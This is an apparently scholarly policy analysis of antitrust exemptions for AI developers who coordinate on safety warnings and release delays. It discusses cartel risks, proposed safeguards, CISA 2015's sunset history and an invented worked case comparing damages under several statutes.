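*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the pipes that protect electrical wiring. Steel companies dominated the business, and a competitor wanted the National Electrical Code to permit plastic pipes. Before the vote, the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting. Allied Tube's recruits included employees who did not work on electrical products and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell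 the recruits how to vote, and the proposal lost 394 to 390.

A jury awarded the plastic pipe company $3.8 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court upheld the result. The jury also found that Allied Tube broke none of the association's rules and acted partly because it believed that plastic pipes were unsafe. Some scientists were concerned that the pipes would give off toxic fumes in a fire. A company can therefore be sincerely concerned about safety and still try to exclude a cheaper product, so a test of motive alone is a weak safeguard.

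| Case | What might have revealed the problem | What to look for in AI |
|---|---|---|
| American carmakers | Outsiders had devices that the group called impossible | A smaller developer has a working safeguard, but the leaders say only a delay will help |
| European carmakers | Engineers agreed on features that customers would notice | A safety group discusses planned usage limits or the abilities of future products |
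| Hydrolevel | A rival's executive helped interpret the rule | Developers' employees decide whether a competitor's model passes |
| Allied Tube | New members arrived in large numbers for one vote | Companies recruit affiliates or suppliers just before a vote on open-weight models |

### What leading AI developers could gain

A safety agreement could help the leading AI developers in at least three ways. They could slow rivals by adopting an evaluation that costs millions of dollars to run. They could exclude open-weight developers by requiring companies to be able to shut down every copy of their models. And they could protect their profits by agreeing to wait before replacing models that still sell well.

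As an alternative, Hanley and Rao propose carefully structured safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". This is reasonable for warnings and tests that are probably lawful already, but it would not protect a binding delay in an emergency.

The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that a permitted cartel could escape the usual pressure of liability. The 2026 bill removes only antitrust liability, so people harmed by a model could still sue its developer for negligence. But courts often consider an industry's usual practice when they decide whether a company was careful enough. If all the leading developers followed the same weak standard, each could cite the others' practice as evidence that it had been careful. Congress could reduce this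 problem by stating that compliance with a protected agreement is no defense to a claim for injury.

Project Glasswing illustrates the concern about exclusion. It gave selected companies early access to Anthropic's Mythos model so they could repair their software. Its more than 40 members include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and JPMorganChase. Madhavi Singh, writing in the University of Chicago's *ProMarket*, objects that Google can secure its browser while smaller browser companies wait, and that CrowdStrike gains an advantage over security companies outside the program. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle are also absent, and Singh finds it unclear how Anthropic decided which companies maintained critical infrastructure.

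Singh warns that courts could treat the project as an illegal group boycott. This seems less likely if Anthropic alone chose the members, because a company can usually decide whom to supply. The risk would be much greater if Google or CrowdStrike had helped decide which of its competitors to exclude. Either way, an excluded browser company remains exposed, so the competitive harm could be similar. Singh suggests asking the Justice Department for a business review letter that would limit what members share, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they use the model for.

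### Whether a delay would cost the leaders money

A company that delays alone loses sales, but companies that delay together don't always. Supporters of coordinated delays therefore can't always distinguish them from cartels by replying that a cartel makes money for its members while a delay costs them sales.

Suppose two developers each make a profit of $100 million a month from their current models. If one releases a better model alone, it earns $130 million and its rival earns $60 million. If both release, they spend more on computing and cut prices to win each other's customers, so each earns $90 million. Each developer would therefore earn $10 million more a month if both delayed than if both released, even though they would give up sales of the new model.

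The result changes if the new models attract customers who had no use for the old ones. If each company would earn $150 million after a joint release, a joint delay costs each $50 million a month. So the reply depends on whether new models mainly enlarge the market or move customers between companies. An enforcer could learn a lot from the forecasts companies made before anyone proposed a delay.

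Members of a price-fixing cartel also face the collective-action problem that Lawfare and others see in the AI race. The payoff argument for a joint delay is sound, but it applies whether the delay protects the public or protects profits.

The effects of a joint delay also depend on companies outside the agreement. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, a defense of the current market from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that AI has not tipped toward a few large companies and that new companies continue to enter and compete. If so, an outsider could quickly take customers from the companies that delayed. But an outsider with a comparable model could also release the dangerous ability that they were trying to withhold. A delay works best as a safety measure when every capable developer joins, which is also when it would be most profitable as a cartel.

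The leaders' interests may also differ. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race when he proposed slowing it. A pause could preserve that lead or give competitors time to catch up, so being ahead is a reason to examine a company's proposal closely but doesn't prove a bad motive.

### Open membership and dangerous applicants

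A statute could require safety groups to admit any developer that meets fair, published conditions. This would address the complaint about Glasswing, and it has a precedent in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The news agency's bylaws let member newspapers make it hard for their local competitors to join. The Supreme Court upheld an order that allowed the agency to restrict membership but not to consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing member.

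Open membership is a much weaker safeguard when developers agree to a delay. If the agreement's real purpose is to keep prices up, admitting more competitors makes it more effective. An agreement to delay instead needs to give every developer the right to refuse to join, or to leave later, without losing access to safety warnings.

Openness also conflicts with security. A careless member might store a dangerous jailbreak where hackers could steal it, and a hostile one might join to collect attack methods. The group therefore must be able to reject applicants, but existing members should not decide whom to reject. An independent administrator could check who controls each applicant, how it stores sensitive material and which employees would have access. A rejected applicant should get written reasons, a chance to fix the problem and a quick appeal. If the reasons are secret, an official with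 a security clearance could review them.

The administrator could also vary what each company receives. When testers find a dangerous flaw, every affected developer might get instructions for blocking it, while only companies with strong security get the prompt that triggers it. This would help a small developer block the flaw without trusting it with the prompt. The method fails when the instructions themselves reveal the flaw, so some companies would have to wait for them.

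Open-weight developers should be able to qualify on the same terms. They cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but they can keep a warning secret and improve their next release. Congress could exclude a company controlled by a hostile government. If that company's models have many American users, the U.S. government could still send it a warning without the technical details.

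### Keeping commercial information out

A ban on exchanging prices and product plans would catch the most obvious abuse. It is also easy to enforce when messages survive, because a revenue forecast does not belong in a report about a jailbreak. But companies can coordinate on more than price. The European carmakers coordinated on the size of a tank, and AI developers could agree on how long a document their models accept, how many requests a subscriber may make, or which subjects their models refuse to discuss. The ban should therefore also cover planned features and release dates, except for facts that the safety work requires.

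Limiting what companies share is harder when they agree to delay releases, because they can't agree on dates without discussing them. An outside administrator could collect each company's plans privately and tell the others only when the restriction starts and ends. But the companies would still learn that nobody in the group will release before the end date, which may be the most commercially valuable fact. No rule on sharing information can prevent this while the delay remains in place.

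Companies also need rules for sensitive information they must share. Merging companies often use a "clean team", a small group that may see a competitor's data but may not pass it to people who set prices or plan products. A developer could use one to test a rival's unreleased model. Its members would report only the safety results to colleagues and would stay out of product planning for a set period afterwards.

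This arrangement reduces leaks but depends on people not using what they have learned. A startup with twelve engineers may have nobody to spare for a separate team, so it could send an outside tester instead. Software needs the same separation as people, because a clean team does little to prevent leaks if the developer gives the test results to an AI agent that also helps design its next product.

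The U.S. Senate text of the 2026 bill requires "reasonable internal controls" but does not define them or mention separate teams. The requirement also applies only to the recipient of information, so a company that sends a rival too much does not break it. Congress could require both companies to let only named people see the information and to record what each of them saw.

### Outside evaluators as the trigger

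A delay is less likely to be a cover for a cartel if only an outside evaluator can trigger it, as in the mutual-auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, and if the companies published the threshold in advance. They could not then invent a danger just before a new competitor launches.

The companies could still influence the result by choosing the evaluator or the threshold. A threshold that the leaders' models barely pass might stop a rival's model, just as a competitor used the boiler code against Hydrolevel. Companies that want a delay could also set the threshold so low that every new model fails.

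Karpf doubts that private evaluators can be independent. Amodei compared his proposed evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. An evaluator who earns a fraction of that may hope for a job there, and one who earns as much may depend on the industry's money. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

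This criticism is mainly about evaluators who overlook danger to please a developer. A cartel's evaluators would instead face pressure to find a danger that justifies the delay their clients want. Congress could address both problems by having officials assign evaluators from an approved list, paying them from a common fund and barring them from working for the tested companies for two years. A second evaluator should repeat any test that triggers a long delay. These measures would not guarantee a correct result, particularly when few people have the skill to run the test.

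### Officials at the table

Government lawyers who attend a meeting can stop a discussion of prices immediately, and can ask why a six-month delay is necessary when the repair will take six weeks. Competitors would probably speak more carefully in front of them. But officials cannot hear what executives say in private, and a government that encourages cooperation may not look hard for abuse. The American carmakers' alleged conspiracy lasted for years while the government was encouraging them to work together.

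Officials may also have their own reasons for wanting a delay. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence had been asked to report informally to a White House office, an arrangement that raised concerns about the center's independence. An antitrust lawyer from the Justice Department or the FTC should therefore attend alongside any technical official. Their attendance should not count as approval, because companies could then cite an official's silence as a defense.

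This safeguard is practical only for planned discussions of a delay, because an engineer with an urgent warning should not have to find a government lawyer before giving it.

The carmakers' settlements offer a less burdensome safeguard that works even when officials don't attend the companies' meetings. The 1982 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California barred the companies from agreeing not to file individual statements with regulators. An AI statute could go further and require each company that joins an agreement to delay to submit its own test results and its own estimate of how long a repair will take. If one company thinks a filter would solve the problem in two weeks, officials should know that before the group agrees to a six-month delay.

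### A narrower restriction

Even a well-documented danger does not justify every restriction. Suppose tests show that a new model gives expert help with growing viruses. Instead of withholding the model from everyone, the developers might be able to block biology questions or offer it only to vetted customers. A least-restrictive-means test would require them to choose the option that harms competition least while still dealing with the danger. Unlike a test of purpose, it would exclude sincere companies that ask for too much as well as insincere ones.

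Applying the test strictly would also punish reasonable decisions, because a plaintiff's lawyer can nearly always imagine a slightly shorter delay, especially after a repair turns out to be easy. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court said that antitrust law does not require businesses to use anything like the least restrictive means. Congress could instead ask whether a substantially less restrictive measure would have worked about as well, given what the companies knew at the time. The companies should have to write down the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Officials would need technical advice to judge those reasons.

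### Records and penalties for abuse

Records make the other safeguards enforceable. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept good minutes of their talks, the companies or a plaintiff could use them to show whether the talks covered only safety. But people who plan to break the law leave those plans out of the minutes, so companies should also have to keep messages between participants, including those on personal phones. Urgent warnings need only a simple log.

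Before companies discuss delaying a release, each should also file its existing release schedule and sales forecasts with the Justice Department. These records would stay sealed unless someone challenged the agreement. They would help a court work out how long the agreement had delayed a model and whether a company had expected to profit from waiting. Companies that expected to negotiate might prepare misleading schedules, so the Department should be able to compare the schedules with earlier internal plans.

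The 1982 carmakers' judgment shows what enforcement powers could look like. It let the Justice Department inspect relevant records, interview employees and demand written reports, under oath if necessary. The companies also had to file certain agreements, such as those restricting publicity about their research. If the Department did not act on a filing, it could still sue later.

Finally, Congress should remove protection from a company that hid its motive or misused the information, and from anyone who knowingly helped. The threat deters companies that expect to be caught, but a harsh rule could discourage honest ones from joining. A startup that relied on false test results should therefore keep its protection, and a company that makes a minor paperwork error should get a deadline to correct it. A company that secretly discusses prices should lose its protection from the day the talks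 began.

Daimler's role in the European case suggests that insiders may be the best source of evidence. An AI statute should keep the existing rewards for companies that confess to a cartel and protect employees who report one. It should also protect employees who report abuse that is not a crime, such as exaggerated test results, because the safety agreement itself may be legal.

### What the 2026 bill includes and omits

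| Safeguard | The 2026 bill | Where it would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | No rule | Warnings and joint testing |
| Ban on exchanging prices and product plans | Bars price and cost exchanges under the sharing clause only; omits product plans | All agreements |
| Separate teams | "Reasonable internal controls", without details | Tests of unreleased models; delays |
| Outside evaluators | No rule | Delays |
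| Officials at meetings | No rule; advance written notice of a delay | Planned talks about delays |
| Least restrictive means | No rule | Delays |
| Record keeping | No rule | All agreements, with a simple log for warnings |
| Loss of protection for abuse | The defense fails without good faith and an exclusive purpose; a recipient also loses it by misusing information | All agreements |

The bill relies mostly on a court's later judgment of why companies acted. The burden of proof gives companies a reason to keep good records, but the bill does not require any, and a company may decide that keeping few is safer. If every exchange required every safeguard, Google could afford the lawyers and administrators, but a startup might stop sharing warnings. For warnings, Congress could require only a log, a ban on sharing commercial information, and basic internal controls. It could reserve outside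 evaluators, attendance by officials, and sealed release schedules for agreed delays.

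## Setting an end date and terms of renewal

Congress cannot know in advance whether these safeguards will work, so it also has to decide when to review the law. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This limits the damage from a badly written exemption and gives Congress a deadline for studying the results. It also shifts the burden of getting a bill through both chambers from customers who oppose the exemption to companies that want to keep it, because the exemption ends if Congress does nothing. The 2007 commission wanted an end date on every antitrust exemption. The insurance and farm exemptions, which have no end date, have lasted for generations.

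An end date does not guarantee a serious review. The 2004 law that lets a price fixer who confesses pay only actual damages originally had a five-year term. Congress extended it by one year in 2009 and by ten more in 2010, and made it permanent in 2020. In the 2010 extension, Congress ordered GAO to study the law's effects, but GAO published the study in 2011, too late to influence that renewal.

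### How CISA 2015 expired twice

CISA 2015 is a closer precedent for an AI statute, and its end date has caused much more trouble. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* gives the law's original term as December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025. Congress did not renew the law by that date, and the federal government shut down the next day. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the first lapse lasted six weeks and the second, early in 2026, lasted three days.

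| Extension | New end date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 | 11 weeks |
| February 3, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | 34 weeks |
| September 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 10 weeks |

In early December 2026, the law was days from expiring again. All three extensions were part of funding bills that Congress had to pass for other reasons. Fein points out in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* that the February extension changed only the law's expiration date.

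Hardly anyone in this dispute wants the information sharing law to end. Trump administration officials have asked for a straightforward extension. The House version of the annual defense bill contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked the negotiators on November 1 to keep the House provision.

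The main obstacle to a long-term renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law. He will support one only if Congress also restricts how federal officials press social media companies to remove speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul canceled a 2025 committee meeting expected to consider a renewal. The end date therefore gave one senator leverage over a popular law, which he used in a dispute unrelated to antitrust.

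The deadline did prompt a House committee to vote unanimously in 2025 for a bill that would renew the law through 2035 with selected changes. But the full House had not voted on it by October 2026, and Congress instead kept passing extensions that changed only the expiration date.

### What happened to sharing during the lapses

In-house professionals called the first lapse the shutdown's most tangible effect on the private sector, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks*, and executives began to reassess what they disclosed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that without the law's explicit authorizations, private exchanges of threat information and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse".

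Leaders of two sharing groups reported little change in sharing after the 2025 lapse. Errol Weiss, the security chief of a group for health companies, said the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among the group's members, in an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*. Weiss thought it had mainly damaged companies' willingness to share with the federal government. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a similar group for security companies, told Roll Call a year after the original expiry that there had not been "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share.

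Both men want Congress to renew the law, which makes their admission that sharing continued more believable. But they were giving impressions, and the inspector general's yearly totals stop at 2024. The lapses were also short, and companies had good reason to expect a renewal, so the lapses are little evidence of what would happen if the protection ended for good.

Established groups also had other legal protection. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* reports that some industry sharing centers already offer their members such protection, though one person interviewed expected that replacing the law would take "complicated legal agreements". Members of the Frontier Model Forum might rely on similar protection. A startup that had never shared anything with a rival would be more like Daniel's newcomers, and its lawyer could reasonably advise it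 to wait until Congress decides.

This experience also supports the view that ordinary antitrust law already permits most sharing of technical warnings. If fear of antitrust liability had been the main obstacle to sharing, members of the health group should have shared noticeably less in October 2025. They had no such fallback when sharing with the government, where the law also protects their submissions from public disclosure.

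### The case for a permanent law

The U.S. Senate text of the 2026 bill has no end date and does not require a review. CISA 2015 gives the bill's sponsors a decent argument for this choice. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), repeated short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to plan their information sharing. A developer may not want to spend months negotiating a joint testing program if the legal protection could disappear during a budget dispute. Congress can always repeal a permanent law that works badly.

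But a determined senator can block a repeal as easily as a renewal. The same kind of standoff would have kept a permanent CISA 2015 in force even if the law had turned out to be harmful. That risk is small for a law about malware signatures, but much larger for one that lets the biggest AI developers agree to withhold products.

The bill's permanence is also open to challenge by a plaintiff if CISA 2015 expires, because the bill takes its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from that law. A court would probably still apply the definitions, since Congress plainly meant the exemption to continue, but the sponsors could prevent the dispute by copying them into the bill.

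The two clauses should have different end dates. Sharing depends on habits that take years to form, so the sharing clause could last eight years. The delay clause is riskier, so it should expire sooner, with renewal depending on evidence that it works.

### Choosing a term when the technology changes in months

A three-year term for the delay clause is more realistic than six months or a year. Congress needs time to gather evidence and hold hearings, and a very short term would probably lead to automatic extensions like those CISA 2015 has received. AI models change fast, which favors a shorter term, but limits on each agreement can deal with that.

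The exact expiration date matters too. CISA 2015 expired on September 30, the last day of the federal budget year, just as Congress was failing to fund the government. The last weeks of a Congress are also a bad time for a law to expire, because unfinished bills die when that Congress ends. If Congress passed an AI statute in the spring of 2027, it could avoid both periods by having the delay clause expire on April 30, 2030 and the sharing clause on April 30, 2035.

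| Question | Sharing clause | Delay clause |
|---|---|---|
| First term | Eight years | Three years |
| Independent review | Due one year before expiry | Due one year before expiry |
| Can an agency update the list of risks? | Yes | No |
| Does new AI regulation end it early? | No | Yes, where the regulation covers the same danger |

An independent body should carry out each review, and GAO is the obvious candidate. GAO published a report on AI and cybersecurity on November 20, 2026, three weeks before CISA 2015 was due to expire. According to Bureaucracy Times, the report conveyed experts' desire for a long-term renewal without mentioning the deadline. Although the report was not a review of the law, it illustrates why Congress should specify each review's subject and due date in the statute. For the delay clause, GAO could start with the yearly reports to Congress and add an estimate of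 customers' losses. It should have access to the sealed evidence.

If no company has used the delay clause in three years, GAO should ask why. Companies might not have needed it, or they might not have trusted it to protect them, and these explanations would support opposite decisions about renewal.

An end date is a poor way to keep definitions current. The Congressional Research Service notes that CISA 2015 does not explicitly cover AI, industrial control systems, or devices that connect networks, such as home routers. Daniel thinks the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires, but wants Congress to add distillation attacks. The February extension included none of this. An agency that could add risks to the sharing clause by regulation would not have to wait for a renewal. Each addition could expire after two years unless the agency published new evidence for it, which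 would keep the list from only growing.

### Ending the delay clause when regulation arrives

The best argument for letting companies coordinate a delay is that no public authority can order one. If Congress later required developers to stop work on a model that crossed a danger threshold, as Felstead would prefer, that argument would be much weaker. Ferguson's complaint about companies that want both regulation and an exemption would also be easier to answer, because the new rules would replace the exemption.

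The statute could end the delay clause for a particular danger on the day a binding federal rule takes effect that sets out when developers must hold back a model because of that danger. A rule about biological weapons would then leave the clause in place for hacking. A trigger such as "comprehensive federal AI legislation" would be too vague, because companies and plaintiffs would argue for years over whether a given law was comprehensive. Ending the clause when the rule takes effect, rather than when Congress passes it, would avoid a gap in which companies had neither a rule to obey nor permission to coordinate. The Attorney General could publish a notice confirming the date.

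This trigger would give companies that valued their freedom to coordinate one more reason to lobby against regulation. The sharing clause should not have such a trigger, since developers subject to new safety rules would probably have more to warn each other about.

### Agreements still in force on the last day

When a law expires, companies need to know whether it still protects what they did while it was in force. CISA 2015 continues to protect any authorized action that happened before it expired, so a bank that sent a rival a malware report in August 2025 can still use the exemption if someone sues in 2027. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) describes the expiry as creating additional legal uncertainty for sharing without the law's protections.

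An AI statute should keep that rule, but the rule works only for conduct with a definite date, such as sending a warning. Withholding a model goes on for weeks. If developers signed an agreement before the law expired and were still withholding their models afterwards, a plaintiff could argue that the law protected only the signing and that the later withholding was an ordinary output restriction. The companies might then release their models on the expiry date, even if nobody had fixed the danger.

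Congress could let an existing delay run to its own end date, but for no more than 60 days after the clause expires. The companies could not extend the delay or add models to it. Without the cap, companies that expected the clause to lapse might sign a two-year agreement on its last day. The companies' duties to keep records and protect each other's information should continue after the antitrust protection ends.

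The statute should also specify what happens if Congress renews it late. The February 2026 extension of CISA 2015 replaced the old end date with a new one, so the U.S. Code's *Effective period* showed one unbroken term from December 2015 to September 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a note from the law firm Wiley, calls the extension retroactive to the original expiry. But Bureaucracy Times, citing the cybersecurity agency's guidance, treats the protections as absent during both lapses. The statute's text favors Wiley's reading, and a company sued over an exchange in October 2025 could rely on it.

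Even so, a company deciding in October 2025 whether to send a warning could not know what Congress would pass in February. Senator Gary Peters proposed a renewal that would have expressly covered the lapse, but retroactive protection does not help if a lawyer already stopped the warning from being sent. Congress could avoid this problem by letting the sharing clause's protection continue for one year after the end date. Companies would have time to change their arrangements, and a short budget dispute would not interrupt urgent calls.

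### A time limit on each agreement

The statute's end date limits the period in which companies may make protected agreements, but not how long any one agreement may last. The 2026 bill sets neither limit.

Suppose the delay clause expires on April 30, 2030. On February 4 of that year, three developers discover that their new models can help design a dangerous virus. They notify the Justice Department and begin a delay, which the Attorney General approves until May 31. When the clause expires, the companies can no longer make new protected agreements, but their existing agreement continues to May 31 under the 60-day rule. If Congress renews the clause in March, the agreement still ends on May 31. To delay longer, the companies would have to apply again and show why the danger required more time.

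Each approval could cover at most 90 days beyond the 45 that companies get by giving notice. The full delay of 135 days could use up the whole American lead over foreign models that Meserole described to Congress. A short limit also gives the companies a reason to work on the repair, because they have to report their progress before they can get an extension.

A fixed end date is also risky because the companies may feel free to release their models when it arrives, even if the repair has failed. Each company can still decide on its own to wait longer, but it would again fear losing customers to the others. The Attorney General should therefore decide on an extension before the current approval expires. If a company applies at least 30 days before that date, it should keep its protection until the decision, for up to 30 days after the approval expires.

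Programs for sharing warnings do not need such tight time limits, because they do not restrict any company's output, however long they run. Companies with a certificate for joint testing could renew it every three years, mainly to update the list of participants and the rules on who may see a rival's unreleased model.

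## A worked case: one joint release delay under four statutes

Rules on filing, proof and damages interact, so the best way to judge a draft is to apply it to a specific agreement. The case below is invented.

Four developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, are each about to release a new model. An outside evaluator tests the models and reports that all four could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The same day (day 0), the developers sign a contract to hold back the models for 60 days while they build safeguards together. They do not invite a fifth developer, Elm, whose next model the evaluator has not tested.

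Business customers later sue, alleging that they overpaid for the old models and lost the work that the new ones would have done.

| Developer | Loss its customers claim |
|---|---|
| Alder | $100 million |
| Birch | $60 million |
| Cedar | $30 million |
| Dogwood | $10 million |
| Total | $200 million |

The calculations assume that the loss built up evenly, at about $3.33 million a day, and that customers who win prove all of it. The second assumption favors the customers, because each developer might have waited a few weeks after reading the evaluator's report even without an agreement, and the agreement would not have caused the losses from those weeks.

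### With no statute

The developers file nothing and can start the delay on day 0. The Justice Department, the FTC, a state or a customer can ask a court to end it. The signed contract proves the agreement, so the case depends mainly on which test the court applies.

Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to use the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, which could help here. Courts also have an intermediate test, the "quick look", for agreements that anyone with a basic grasp of economics would expect to harm competition. A court using it would skip the detailed study of the market and ask the developers for their justification. Their main justification is safety, which does not count as a benefit to competition, so they could easily lose under any of the three tests. They would then owe:

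3 × $200 million = $600 million, plus the customers' legal fees

A business review letter would not remove this risk, because it does not bind customers. Felstead thinks a developer's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a joint pause even if the companies can verify it.

### How Dogwood could owe almost everything

The customers can collect the full $600 million from any one defendant. Suppose Alder settles for $70 million, Birch for $40 million and Cedar for $20 million. The court subtracts those payments after trebling the loss:

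$600 million − $130 million = $470 million

Dogwood owes the rest, plus fees, and cannot make the others contribute. Its own customers lost $10 million, which trebles to $30 million, and Dogwood would pay nearly 16 times that trebled figure. If courts subtracted settlements before trebling, Dogwood would owe 3 × $70 million, or $210 million.

### Under the NCRPA as it stands

The developers may notify the Justice Department and the FTC up to day 90. Their joint work on safeguards qualifies as research, but the delay does not, because the law excludes agreements that restrict how a party provides its products.

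The developers might reply that they need the delay to finish the joint work. Congress allowed that kind of argument under some of the law's exclusions, such as the one for exchanging sales information, but not under this one. The same plaintiffs can therefore still ask a court to stop the delay, and the developers need the same justification as before and could still owe $600 million plus fees.

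If Congress added an exception for safety pauses, as Felstead proposes, and the developers filed in time, they would instead owe $200 million plus interest and fees. Three years of interest at an assumed 4% a year would add about $25 million. The court would have to use the rule of reason and, where appropriate, consider worldwide capacity, so the developers could point to foreign models that customers might have used instead. They could not defend the delay by telling the jury that the agencies had received their notification and did not object, because the law makes the agencies' response inadmissible for that purpose.

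### Under the 2026 bill

The developers write to the head of the Antitrust Division, naming the biological risk and describing the 60-day restriction. They may start it on day 0, as soon as they send the notice.

If customers sue, the developers must prove that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. The evaluator's report is good evidence of both. The developers owe nothing under antitrust law if the defense succeeds, and $600 million plus fees if it fails.

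If a lawyer thinks the defense has an 80% chance of success, the expected damages are 20% of $600 million, or $120 million. Under a law that offered only detrebling, the expected damages would be the same with a 60% chance of losing $200 million. The bill's defense is therefore worth more than detrebling only if it cuts the chance of losing to less than a third of what it would be without the defense.

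The Attorney General can ask a court to stop the delay if the developers fail to prove their defense or if the delay is likely to increase the covered risks overall. If Elm's model has the same dangerous ability and weaker security, and customers switch to it during the delay, the delay may make the public less safe. The four could reduce this danger by warning Elm, and the bill's sharing clause would protect the warning, but the bill does not require one. Developers could easily fail to warn a company like Elm. Just Security points out that SpaceXAI and all startups are outside the Frontier Model Forum.

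### Under a certificate law

An exact copy of the export law would not help, because the developers would fail its test of harm to American competition. If Congress instead kept its procedure but used a test based on the medical countermeasures law, the developers would have to show that any substantial harm to competition is reasonably necessary to reduce the danger.

The developers apply to the Commerce Department on day 0. The *Export Trading Company Act of 1982* gives the department ten days to publish a notice naming the applicants and describing their plan, so Elm and the customers would learn of the delay by day 10. If the notice appears that day, the developers can get a certificate on day 40 at the earliest. An ordinary application could take until day 90, a month after the delay ends.

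The certificate protects only what the developers do while it is in force. If they start on day 0 and receive it on day 40, they could owe:

- for the first 40 days, 3 × $133 million = $400 million
- for the last 20 days, $67 million, without trebling

The total is $467 million, plus fees. To win the second amount, customers would have to sue within two years of learning of the violation and overcome the certificate's presumption of compliance. If they failed to overcome the presumption, they would have to pay the developers' costs of defending that claim.

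The developers could avoid treble damages by starting the joint delay on day 40, but until then each would have to hold back its model on its own. A group that already had a certificate for joint testing might be protected sooner. If the government accepted the delay as an amendment to that certificate, the protection would date from the day of the application.

Commerce or the Attorney General can block the certificate, and anyone harmed by the decision can challenge it in court. Applying carries little legal risk, because customers cannot use a refusal as evidence in an antitrust suit. The certificate also covers claims under state unfair competition law, which the 2026 bill may not cover.

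### Under a prior-approval law with a 45-day wait

This law uses the same test but requires the Attorney General's approval, which gives full protection from the day it is granted. The timetable follows the U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping*. If the developers file the agreement and their evidence on day 0 and the notice appears on day 10, the wait ends on day 45. The government could end it earlier, on day 24. If officials asked for more evidence and received it on day 50, a new 45-day period would run until day 95.

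Developers who started the delay on day 0 anyway would be unprotected for the first 45 days, during which customers lost $150 million. They could owe $450 million plus fees for that period and nothing for the last 15 days. If they waited for approval, they would owe nothing, but the joint delay would begin six weeks after the evaluator's warning.

The Attorney General can stop the delay by refusing approval, and the current administration might well do so. One U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert, who preferred business review letters to an exemption, lacked confidence in today's antitrust agencies.

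The shipping law has some useful rules for Elm's situation. It keeps carriers' supporting documents confidential but leaves the agreement itself public. Carriers that form a conference (a group that coordinates rates or services) must admit others on reasonable and equal terms and let members leave without penalty. If a member asks, an independent body must police the agreement. Another rule lets a conference member set its own rate or service terms after at most five days' notice. Congress should be more careful with that one, because a similar right for AI developers would let Birch release its model during the delay.

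The mixed procedure suggested earlier, which requires notice for the first 45 days and approval for the rest, would cover all 60 days if the Attorney General approved the last 15, and only the first 45 otherwise.

### If the developers extend the delay twice

The safeguards fail, and the developers extend the delay by 60 days on day 60 and again on day 120. At the same daily rate, the customers' loss reaches $600 million, or $1.8 billion after trebling.

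The 2026 bill gives customers little protection against this. The developers would probably need to send a new notice each time, but nobody has to examine why the repair is taking so long. If the developers forgot to send the new notices, a court might find the last 120 days unprotected, which would cost them 3 × $400 million, or $1.2 billion.

The prior-approval law has the opposite fault. To extend a 60-day delay without a gap, the developers must apply 45 days before it ends, on day 15, when they may not know whether the safeguards will work. The certificate law handles extensions better because it backdates approved amendments.

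### If an email mentions protecting prices

On day 3, Alder's head of sales writes to its chief executive that the delay will also keep prices up until summer. Under the per se rule, the developers' motives make little difference to the customers' case. Under the 2026 bill, the email could send the case to a jury and cost Alder $600 million. If the email raises Alder's chance of losing from 10% to 50%, Alder's expected damages rise from $60 million to $300 million, even though the email changes neither the danger nor the customers' loss.

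The other three could argue that the bill still protects them, since it requires only two companies with the right purpose. If a court accepted this argument, Alder might face the whole sum alone. If the court rejected it, Dogwood could lose protection because of what a salesperson at another company wrote.

The certificate and prior-approval laws handle the email better, because officials ask whether the restriction is necessary. The email would matter mainly if it showed that Alder had lied to the officials. Fraud makes a certificate void from the beginning, which would bring back treble damages for the full 60 days.

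### If the danger proves unreal

On day 42, the evaluator discovers a grading error and finds that the models' instructions would not have worked. With no statute, the error hardly matters, because a court that refuses to weigh safety treats a false alarm the same as a real danger.

The 2026 bill protects an honest mistake because the U.S. Senate text defines a covered risk as the "potential" for harm, and the defense depends on the developers' purpose. This holds even if a competent evaluator would have noticed the error, and the bill doesn't require the developers to tell the Justice Department when they learn of it. But if they then withheld the models for the remaining 18 days, they would have trouble proving their purpose for that period and could owe 3 × $60 million, or $180 million.

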